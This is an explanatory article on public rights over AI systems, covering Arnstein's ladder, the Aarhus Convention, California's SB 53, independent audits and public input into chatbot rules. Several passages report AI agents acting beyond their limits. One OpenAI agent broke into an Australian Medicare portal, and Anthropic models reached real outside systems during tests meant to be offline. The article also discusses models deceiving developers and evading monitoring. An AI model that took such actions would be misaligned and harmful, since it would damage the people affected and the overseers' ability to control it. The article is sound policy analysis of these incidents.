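# Public rights over AI systems: disclosure, goal-setting, approval and shutdown

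## What a public right over an AI system is

A public right over an AI system is a legal claim or power over the system held by people outside the company or agency that runs it. They may use it themselves, by demanding a document or going to court, or an authority that answers to them may use it on their behalf. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer questions, write software, drive cars and sort applications for jobs, loans and welfare, and they usually decide what each system is for, when it goes into use and when it stops. Laws that give anyone else a say are fairly recent. Some only require a developer to publish information, while others let an authority take a system out of use.

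Suppose a city screens applications for income support with an algorithm bought from a private vendor. The algorithm gives each application a risk score by comparing it with past cases, and staff investigate high-scoring applications before paying them. An applicant whose money is late wants to know why. A residents' group suspects that the algorithm singles out one neighbourhood. The city council pays for the algorithm, and a court may have to decide whether it is lawful.

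### Three kinds of right

A disclosure right entitles people to learn about a system, its risks or its failures. The applicant could use one to see her own data and score. Those would not help the residents' group much, because it needs error rates by district and a copy of the contract. Existing law often serves the applicant better than the group. *Participatory AI* (2025) notes that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights to information, access, correction, erasure, objection and human intervention only where their own data is concerned, and prescribes no collective way of taking part.

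A participation right entitles people to a hearing, or to a share in the decision, when someone sets a system's aims or rules or decides how it will be used. In the invented city, the residents' group might have a right to comment before the council votes on the program.

An intervention right lets people block, change, suspend or end a system, or require an authority or court to consider doing so. Residents can almost never switch off a system themselves, but they may have standing, the legal entitlement to bring a particular matter before a court or agency, and the court then has to give an answer. An applicant scored by a program may also be able to insist that a human decide her case again. This is a small intervention, because the program continues to score everyone else.

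All three differ from an invitation. If the head of the benefits office holds a public meeting about the program because she thinks it wise, residents have an invitation. She can skip the meeting next year, or hold it after signing the contract, and they can do nothing about it. Residents have a right if an ordinance requires her to hold the meeting and a resident can get a court to set the contract aside when she doesn't, even though the meeting itself might look the same to someone attending.

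### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the best-known account of the gap between inviting people to participate and giving them real power. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and had seen much participation that changed nothing.

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees or try to cure them of their supposed faults, and she counts neither as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she groups as tokenism. Officials tell residents things, ask for their opinions, or give a few of them seats from which they can advise but not decide. Residents have power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership, they negotiate and share decisions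 with officials. With delegated power, they hold most of the seats or a veto, and with citizen control, they govern the programme themselves.

Arnstein criticises consultation because on its own it "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". In New Haven, officials faced a mostly hostile crowd that wanted to know why residents had no part in drawing up the city's proposal. The officials asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic, but let nobody vote on who would write the plan.

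In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application, and the city gave way. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which it used to hire its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and settled any differences with the city. By Arnstein's count, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared any significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because residents angrily demanded it.

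Even in Philadelphia, federal law gave the elected council a final veto, so Arnstein held that no Model City could reach the top rung. The invented city has the same arrangement. Its council can cancel the vendor's contract, a power the government holds in the residents' name. This is a public right in the broad sense because voters can replace the councillors, but it does nothing for the residents' group while most councillors like the program. Arnstein reports both sides of the argument over whether this arrangement is a defect. Daniel Patrick Moynihan held that city councils do represent the community. Adam Walinsky answered with Bedford-Stuyvesant, a district of 450,000 people in a city of eight million, which got no urban renewal money in the first years of that programme and needed a lawsuit to win its first member of Congress. His example does not show that councils fail in general,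 but it does show how a minority with a particular grievance can go unheard for years under a formally democratic system. People whom a benefits program wrongly flags are likely to be a minority of that kind.

Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was crude, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither residents nor officials are a single bloc. She also listed the arguments against community control: it may fragment public services, cost more, clash with professional standards, put local opportunists in charge, or leave residents running a programme without enough money. The ladder measures only how much control people have over a decision, not what they can do when officials break the rules.

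### The Aarhus Convention

That missing part is the strength of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental decisions that governments signed in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998. It came into force in October 2001, and the United Nations page *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* lists 47 parties. The treaty combines three public rights: to obtain environmental information from authorities, to take part in decisions such as permits for industrial plants, and to go to a court or similar body when an authority denies either of these rights or breaks environmental law.

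A committee of independent legal experts hears complaints, including from the public, about governments that do not comply. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects and annotates the committee's findings, which explain what authorities must do to hear people properly. An authority must take "due account" of public comments, which means seriously considering every comment and showing how it handled each one, with reasons for any it rejects. The public, including people living near a project, does not get a veto, as the committee held in a Spanish case. The authority must handle the comments itself, and in a Lithuanian case the committee objected to a procedure in which the developer's consultant wrote the replies. In a Dutch case, the national government and the provinces had already made a political deal on a plan, so the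 consultation could not realistically have led to its rejection.

The right can also apply again after the original decision. The committee treats a plant's permitted lifetime as one of its operating conditions, and found it "inconceivable" that a nuclear power station could run for 60 years instead of 40 without potentially significant effects on the environment. The public must therefore have a say in the extension. A comparable rule for software would reopen public comment whenever the city renews the contract or puts the program to a new use.

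Most of this would count as consultation, the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder. But it supplies some of the assurance that she found missing, because an authority that ignores the comments breaks the law and people can take it to court. An enforceable right to be consulted, though low on the ladder, may be worth more than a seat on a board that meets only when the mayor chooses.

The treaty does not cover the invented city's program, because welfare screening is not an environmental matter. But the treaty's history contains two warnings for anyone who would copy it, one of which concerns vendors. Ebbesson (2011), in *Public Participation and Privatisation in Environmental Matters*, observes that privatising public functions can significantly affect the scope of participatory rights, including access to information. If a city buys its algorithm, the vendor may own the documents that the public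 most wants to see.

The other is that governments maintain the system that judges them. According to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), the EU and its member states proposed at the parties' November 2025 meeting to postpone findings that the committee had recently adopted, saying there had been too little time to assess them. The parties agreed to postpone only the decision on the United Kingdom's cases. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, two legal scholars who criticise the episode, reply that the previous six meetings had followed the same timetable. They also say that the committee's findings are not directly binding, but that once the parties endorse them, they shape how lawyers should read the treaty. Schneider and Andrusevych say that endorsed findings are binding without dispute, which seems too strong given that Barritt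 and Leino-Sandberg dispute it. Funding is a clearer problem. The Council's note put the funds available for 2026 at around $20,000. In July 2026 EEB's *Aarhus Convention* (2026), an article from a network of environmental groups, reported that the volunteer committee had a record number of cases and that most governments were still not paying what they owed.

### Accountability, control and the "Right to AI"

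Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues that holding someone responsible for an AI system's mistakes is no substitute for public rights over the system. Individual accountability means finding a person or firm to blame for a particular wrong. It comes too late for people the system has already harmed, and it misses harms that no single decision causes. If caseworkers lose the habit of judging cases because a program does it for them, the service may get worse even though every individual decision may be defensible. An appeal by one applicant also doesn't address whether the city should be screening people at all.

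Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore asks for democratic control, in either a "weak" or a "strong" form. The weak form covers governments' own use of AI. It requires openness about each system, a specific law that permits its use, and supervision by a body that is independent of the executive and could restrict or halt the system. The model for that body is the separate "control" branch of government that the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen proposed and Taiwan partly adopted. The strong form extends to private systems and gives binding powers to the people they affect, for example through citizens' assemblies. Both forms require openness, but openness alone is not enough. Even openness was limited in practice, as the public registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness for many of their systems.

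The weak form looks like the more secure half of the argument. It extends to software a principle that already applies to police powers and taxes, namely that officials need a law behind them. The strong form has to say who counts as affected, and by how much, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons concedes that this is hard to settle and keeps changing. Democratic decisions are also costly, and a city may run a great many algorithms, most of them trivial. (Whether democratising AI is a good idea at all is a separate dispute.)

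Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious claim in *Position: The Right to AI*. They contrast this right with rights to an explanation or to contest a decision, which mostly serve individuals after the event. The "Right to AI" is a "power right", which entitles people collectively to help set a system's objectives, its data practices and the risks it may run. The paper adapts Arnstein's ladder into four tiers according to who is in charge: consumers who can do little more than give feedback, private organisations, governments, and at the top citizens. Critics answer that citizen bodies may lack expertise, fragment regulation or entrench local prejudice. Mushkani and colleagues reply that participation would complement central regulation and that specialists would still set technical parameters in fields such as aviation. In practice, they propose starting lower on the ladder,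 with local AI councils in advisory roles, which Arnstein would have called placation. The councils might later gain authority to make decisions.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) has since turned the idea into administrative duties for a city, including keeping a public register of AI systems, stating who holds decision authority at each key point, and guaranteeing access for auditors. On this view, a city that cannot audit a system, limit its uses or renegotiate its objectives has let private infrastructure into its government. This is a proposal that no legislature has to accept, but it is useful for the invented case because it shows that the council, as well as the residents, can lose control.

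### Before and after a system goes into use

People can exert control at four stages. The first is the choice of objectives, meaning what a system's makers build or instruct it to pursue. The city could ask for a program that finds overpayments, or for one that finds people who are owed money and have not claimed it. The second is training, when the vendor fits the program to past cases. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, the program may learn to do the same. The third is deployment, when the city puts the program into use, and the fourth is operation, which may last for years. The city can easily meet an objection to the objective at the start, but doing so becomes very difficult once staff have reorganised their work around the program's scores.

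Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants the public to focus on which uses to permit and forbid, and sometimes on how a particular workplace, such as a benefits office, uses a system. The argument is that controlling what people may build is usually impractical, because many models can be built with only a laptop and some programming skill. This is true of the city's scoring program, but much less true of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, because they take enormous computing power to train and few companies can make them.

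The law can act at these stages in two ways. Under licensing, an activity is forbidden until an authority permits it, so the city may not score anyone until the council or a regulator has approved the program. Under enforcement afterwards, the city may start when it likes, and an authority steps in if something goes wrong. The two approaches differ in who is harmed by delay and by mistakes. Licensing delays useful programs as well as harmful ones, and officials must judge a system before anyone has seen it at work. Enforcement lets evidence build up first, but that evidence consists of applicants who did not receive money they were due.

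A law can combine a licence with control over objectives. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public write a constitution for AI, a document of principles that developers would train their models to follow. Governments would make this training a condition for deploying a frontier model. An "AI Court" would hear disputes about what the principles require and publish its decisions. The scheme would give the public influence very early, but it would work only if inspectors could tell whether a model follows the document.

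### Six questions

Laws and proposals with similar names can give people very different amounts of power. Six questions help to tell them apart.

1. Who holds the power: members of the public, an elected body, an agency, or the company itself?
2. What triggers it? Some powers need an accident or a proven breach, while others come into play at a fixed date or whenever someone applies for a permit.
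3. At which stage does it apply? A right to comment on objectives is of little use if it arrives with the finished product.
4. Does the authority publish its reasons? Without them an outsider cannot tell a careful decision from a favour, and has little to challenge.
5. Can an outsider start the process, or challenge the result? This depends on standing and on judicial review, a court's examination of whether an authority acted lawfully. It also depends on money, since a right to sue is worth little to an applicant who cannot pay a lawyer.
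6. What happened when someone used it? The rules for Model Cities promised residents "clear and direct access to the decision-making process". Many mayors, Arnstein reports, read the word "access" as permission to keep residents in an advisory role.

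## California's disclosure law and its first year

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. Between the two bills, a group of experts convened by Newsom published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from ARI, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules, quotes Newsom as saying that the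 law "does a little, not enough".

### What developers must disclose

The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (full text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page). It deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. The news outlet CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the law does not apply to systems that governments use to score people for benefits or fraud,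 so it would not help the applicant in the invented city.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. If the company changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outsiders took part in them. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Companies don't have to publish a transparency report for models they use only internally.

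The law does not set a level of safety that a company's models must meet. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that uses no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. But a large developer must also follow the framework it has published, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once it is in the framework. This requirement is probably the most important provision in the law, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

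Companies may black out trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The term covers four things:

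- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or is injured as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

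California's public records law does not cover these reports. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. From January 2027, the Office must also produce an annual summary without names. Anyone may report an incident to the Office, which must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Who can enforce it

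Only the attorney general can sue a developer for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The law gives nobody the power to delay a release or withdraw a model. A resident who thinks a framework is a sham can write to the attorney general, who does not have to act. SB 53 also overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so residents cannot get stricter ones from their city council.

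The law gives some employees more rights than the public. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks, or gag them by contract, for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the whistleblower every month. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an immediate court order against the company and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections are strong, but they do not cover telling a journalist and they apply to only a small group. Most of a company's engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

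The state has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on whistleblowers. ARI argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law and tightened parts of it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

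### How disclosure is supposed to change conduct

A law that only makes companies publish information can still change what they do. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the best-known account of how this works, under the name "targeted transparency". The government makes an organisation publish specific facts for a specific group of users. Those users notice the facts, understand them and choose differently. The organisation sees the effect of their choices and improves to win them back. If any step fails, the policy fails, however much is published. Disclosure therefore works best when the facts reach people as they are deciding, in a form they can easily use.

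Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles has long been the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 the county began giving restaurants a card with a letter grade from their health inspection: A for at least 90 points out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Different cities in the county made display compulsory at different times, which let Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compare restaurants that had to display their cards with those that did not. They estimated that where display was compulsory, an A raised a restaurant's revenue by 5.7 per cent and a B by 0.7 per cent, while a C lowered it by 1 per cent. Inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie found that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole improvement,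 and the restaurants themselves seemed to have become cleaner.

Later research has cast doubt on the health result. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it using more hospital records and separate data on illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions were bound to fall afterwards. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. Rising scores may not mean cleaner restaurants either, since inspectors can be generous. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. Diners may therefore have responded to the cards, and restaurants to the diners, without anyone becoming less likely to fall ill.

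Even so, Los Angeles sent county inspectors into kitchens and scored every restaurant on the same 100 points. Under SB 53, each frontier developer assesses itself against thresholds that it chooses and can change. The contents page of the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, but they make it hard to compare a company with others or with itself a year earlier.

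Pressure from users is the weakest part of this mechanism. A diner who avoids a restaurant graded C avoids the risk of food poisoning there, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription is no safer from a cyberattack by the model behind it. The victims of such an attack may never have been customers, in which case they have no subscription to cancel. Large business customers, insurers and investors could put pressure on a developer, but SB 53 does not give them anything as easy to act on as a restaurant's letter grade. Legislators and regulators are best placed to respond to the disclosures, but they do so by making rules, whereas the Los Angeles grades work through customers' choices.

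### What came out in 2026, and what did not

The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently. The law made publication compulsory. The public does not know how many incidents companies reported in the first year, because the state's first summary is not due until January 2027. It learned about incidents mainly from the companies' own announcements. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

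In June, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay seems to have done little direct damage, but Australia was lucky, because for about three months its officials could not check what the agent had reached, close the hole it had used or decide whether to warn patients.

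SB 53 would probably not have helped. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident would count as critical only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Even then, the report would have gone to California's government, and foreign governments are not on the list of recipients to which the state may forward it. Newsom has since accepted that the definition may be too narrow. His *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September 2026, told officials to study whether the definition should cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones.

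California's 15-day deadline runs from the date a company discovers an incident, so a shorter deadline would not help if the company has not noticed it. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had got into real third-party systems during security tests that were supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which happened in January but which the company found only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even for a reportable incident, the 15 days would have started seven months late with the same delay in discovery.

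Companies' published accounts of their safeguards can also give readers the wrong impression. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was unlikely. In the public version, it acknowledged gaps in its monitoring of its own agents but left out the details, which might help a model or an attacker evade the monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because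 the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

A member of the public who trusted Anthropic's report would therefore have reached METR's conclusion for a worse reason. The difference matters because models are quickly becoming more capable, so if their limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the reassurance will not last long.

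Similarly, the public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. Using the private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

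### Is disclosure a dead end or a first step?

Ananny and Crawford (2018) had predicted much of this in *Seeing without Knowing*, an influential critique of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. They list ten limits. Transparency can be disconnected from power, so that exposing a problem has no consequences for those responsible and changes nothing. An organisation can hide what matters in a mass of documents. People can see inside a system without understanding it, and a system that keeps changing may no longer match its description. Individuals are also left to find, interpret and act on the information. Ananny and Crawford want people to look at how a system works together with the institutions and people around it, and to ask who can change it.

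Supporters of SB 53 can accept most of that list because they do not expect consumers to discipline developers. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate a fast-moving technology too early, but that people may get hurt if governments wait. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, also prefers disclosure and incident reports to approval before release, because rules can then follow demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

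The first year gives this reply some support. Newsom's September order cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months, as a reason to strengthen the law. Evidence of harm had therefore led the governor to seek tougher rules less than nine months after the law took effect. But much of that evidence came from announcements that SB 53 does not seem to have required, so it is harder to credit the law for this, and companies could stop making such announcements if the news got worse.

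Singer and colleagues see the law as unfinished. They say California will need better evaluation of models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Basic questions also remain open, such as how detailed a framework has to be and which companies the law should cover. The report's case for disclosure depends on the state checking what companies tell it. ARI fears that Congress will instead adopt SB 53 as the national standard and go no further.

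### Audits

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system to certify independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety risks. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, which means a company that expects a bad result can choose not to be audited. An earlier version would have created a state commission and had the state develop minimum standards. According to BSA, a software industry group that welcomed the change, amendments in August removed both and made clear that no developer has to hire an auditor to operate in California.

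METR's work shows what an audit can add. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR's separate *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic discovered the January break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had read them.

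But METR works on terms that the companies agree to. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. In November Anthropic had the right to redact material, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

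SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The point about ties is fair, but they did not stop METR from publishing harsh criticism. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

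Certification could help make evaluators more independent, but qualified people are scarce and change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Financial auditing has a similar, familiar problem, since auditors are paid by the companies they audit.

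Newsom's order goes further than SB 813. In it, he asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to make large developers host verification organisations inside their labs, and whether to require outside verification of the documents that companies file. He also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organisation. If it misses that date, residents cannot sue under the order, which by its terms creates no rights enforceable against the state.

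## Public input into what chatbots are told to do

California's disclosure law leaves a chatbot's objectives to the company that makes it. The company decides whether its chatbot will argue a political case, write erotica or tell a user that a conspiracy theory is false, and writes many of these decisions down. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. Both companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave, and California has asked residents what AI policy should be, but none of the participants could require a response.

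### How a written rule reaches a chatbot

After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to respond as the company wants. In the older method, paid workers compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to replace some of these human comparisons with written principles. The model answers a question meant to provoke a harmful response, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks whichever better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Developers use those choices to reward the model in a further round of training.

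*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of hired workers. But a document of such principles still leaves much open. Honesty and kindness may conflict, for example, and unless the document ranks them, training determines how the model resolves the conflict.

Company staff write the documents that set out how chatbots should behave. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a far longer text that explains its reasoning. OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, staff use the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and outsiders can use it to criticise the company. Users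 can change some of the Spec's defaults, such as tone, but neither they nor the businesses that build on the model can override its top-level rules. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but this duty does not cover a constitution or a Model Spec.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public decision-making about technology, asked about a thousand Americans to supply principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the resulting language model is, to their knowledge, the first trained on principles collected from the public.

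A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not let the researchers match by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything off-topic, which left 275 statements. They counted requests that Anthropic's training method could not fulfil as off-topic. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing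 the constitution could not give the model a way to report anything.

The researchers did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two:

Group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

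If 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.38, even if the first group is large enough to give it a comfortable majority overall. A statement with 90 and 80 per cent support scores 0.72, just below the threshold of 0.723. The researchers reached that threshold by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to the model.

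*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring weakens this objection but doesn't fully answer it. It protects a minority that votes together and is large enough for the software to detect, but members of a small religion might be scattered across both groups and lose in each. The method also leaves out of the constitution whatever the groups disagree about, so the company decides the divisive questions, where it matters most who decides.

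Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it contained more instructions about what to do than about what to avoid. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2 per cent). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness, apparently in favour of Anthropic's version. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

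On political questions, however, the public model declined to answer more often, so its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less than the other model's did. This made it less representative, even though its rules came from a representative sample. The participants had asked for impartiality, so this is not necessarily a fault, but it shows that following people's instructions is different from reflecting their opinions.

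Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained on a constitution follow a specific principle. In its tests, these models followed prohibitions well but struggled with positively worded principles, which is a concern for a public constitution made up mostly of such principles.

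The public model was a research model, and Anthropic did not put the whole public constitution into its products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one clause to train a model it released. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 describes a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise. The experiment showed that a company can train a model on the public's principles with little loss in performance, but Anthropic was free to decide afterwards how many of them to use.

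### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a test with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. OpenAI showed each person between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible responses to each, and asked them to rank the responses and explain their rankings. It did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

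OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This is imperfect evidence that the public approves of the Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that another model might apply it differently. It also says that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

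The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned them into proposed amendments, as did an AI model in a parallel trial, and OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the outcome. OpenAI accepted a clarification that its models may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic. Despite substantial support, it refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product development.

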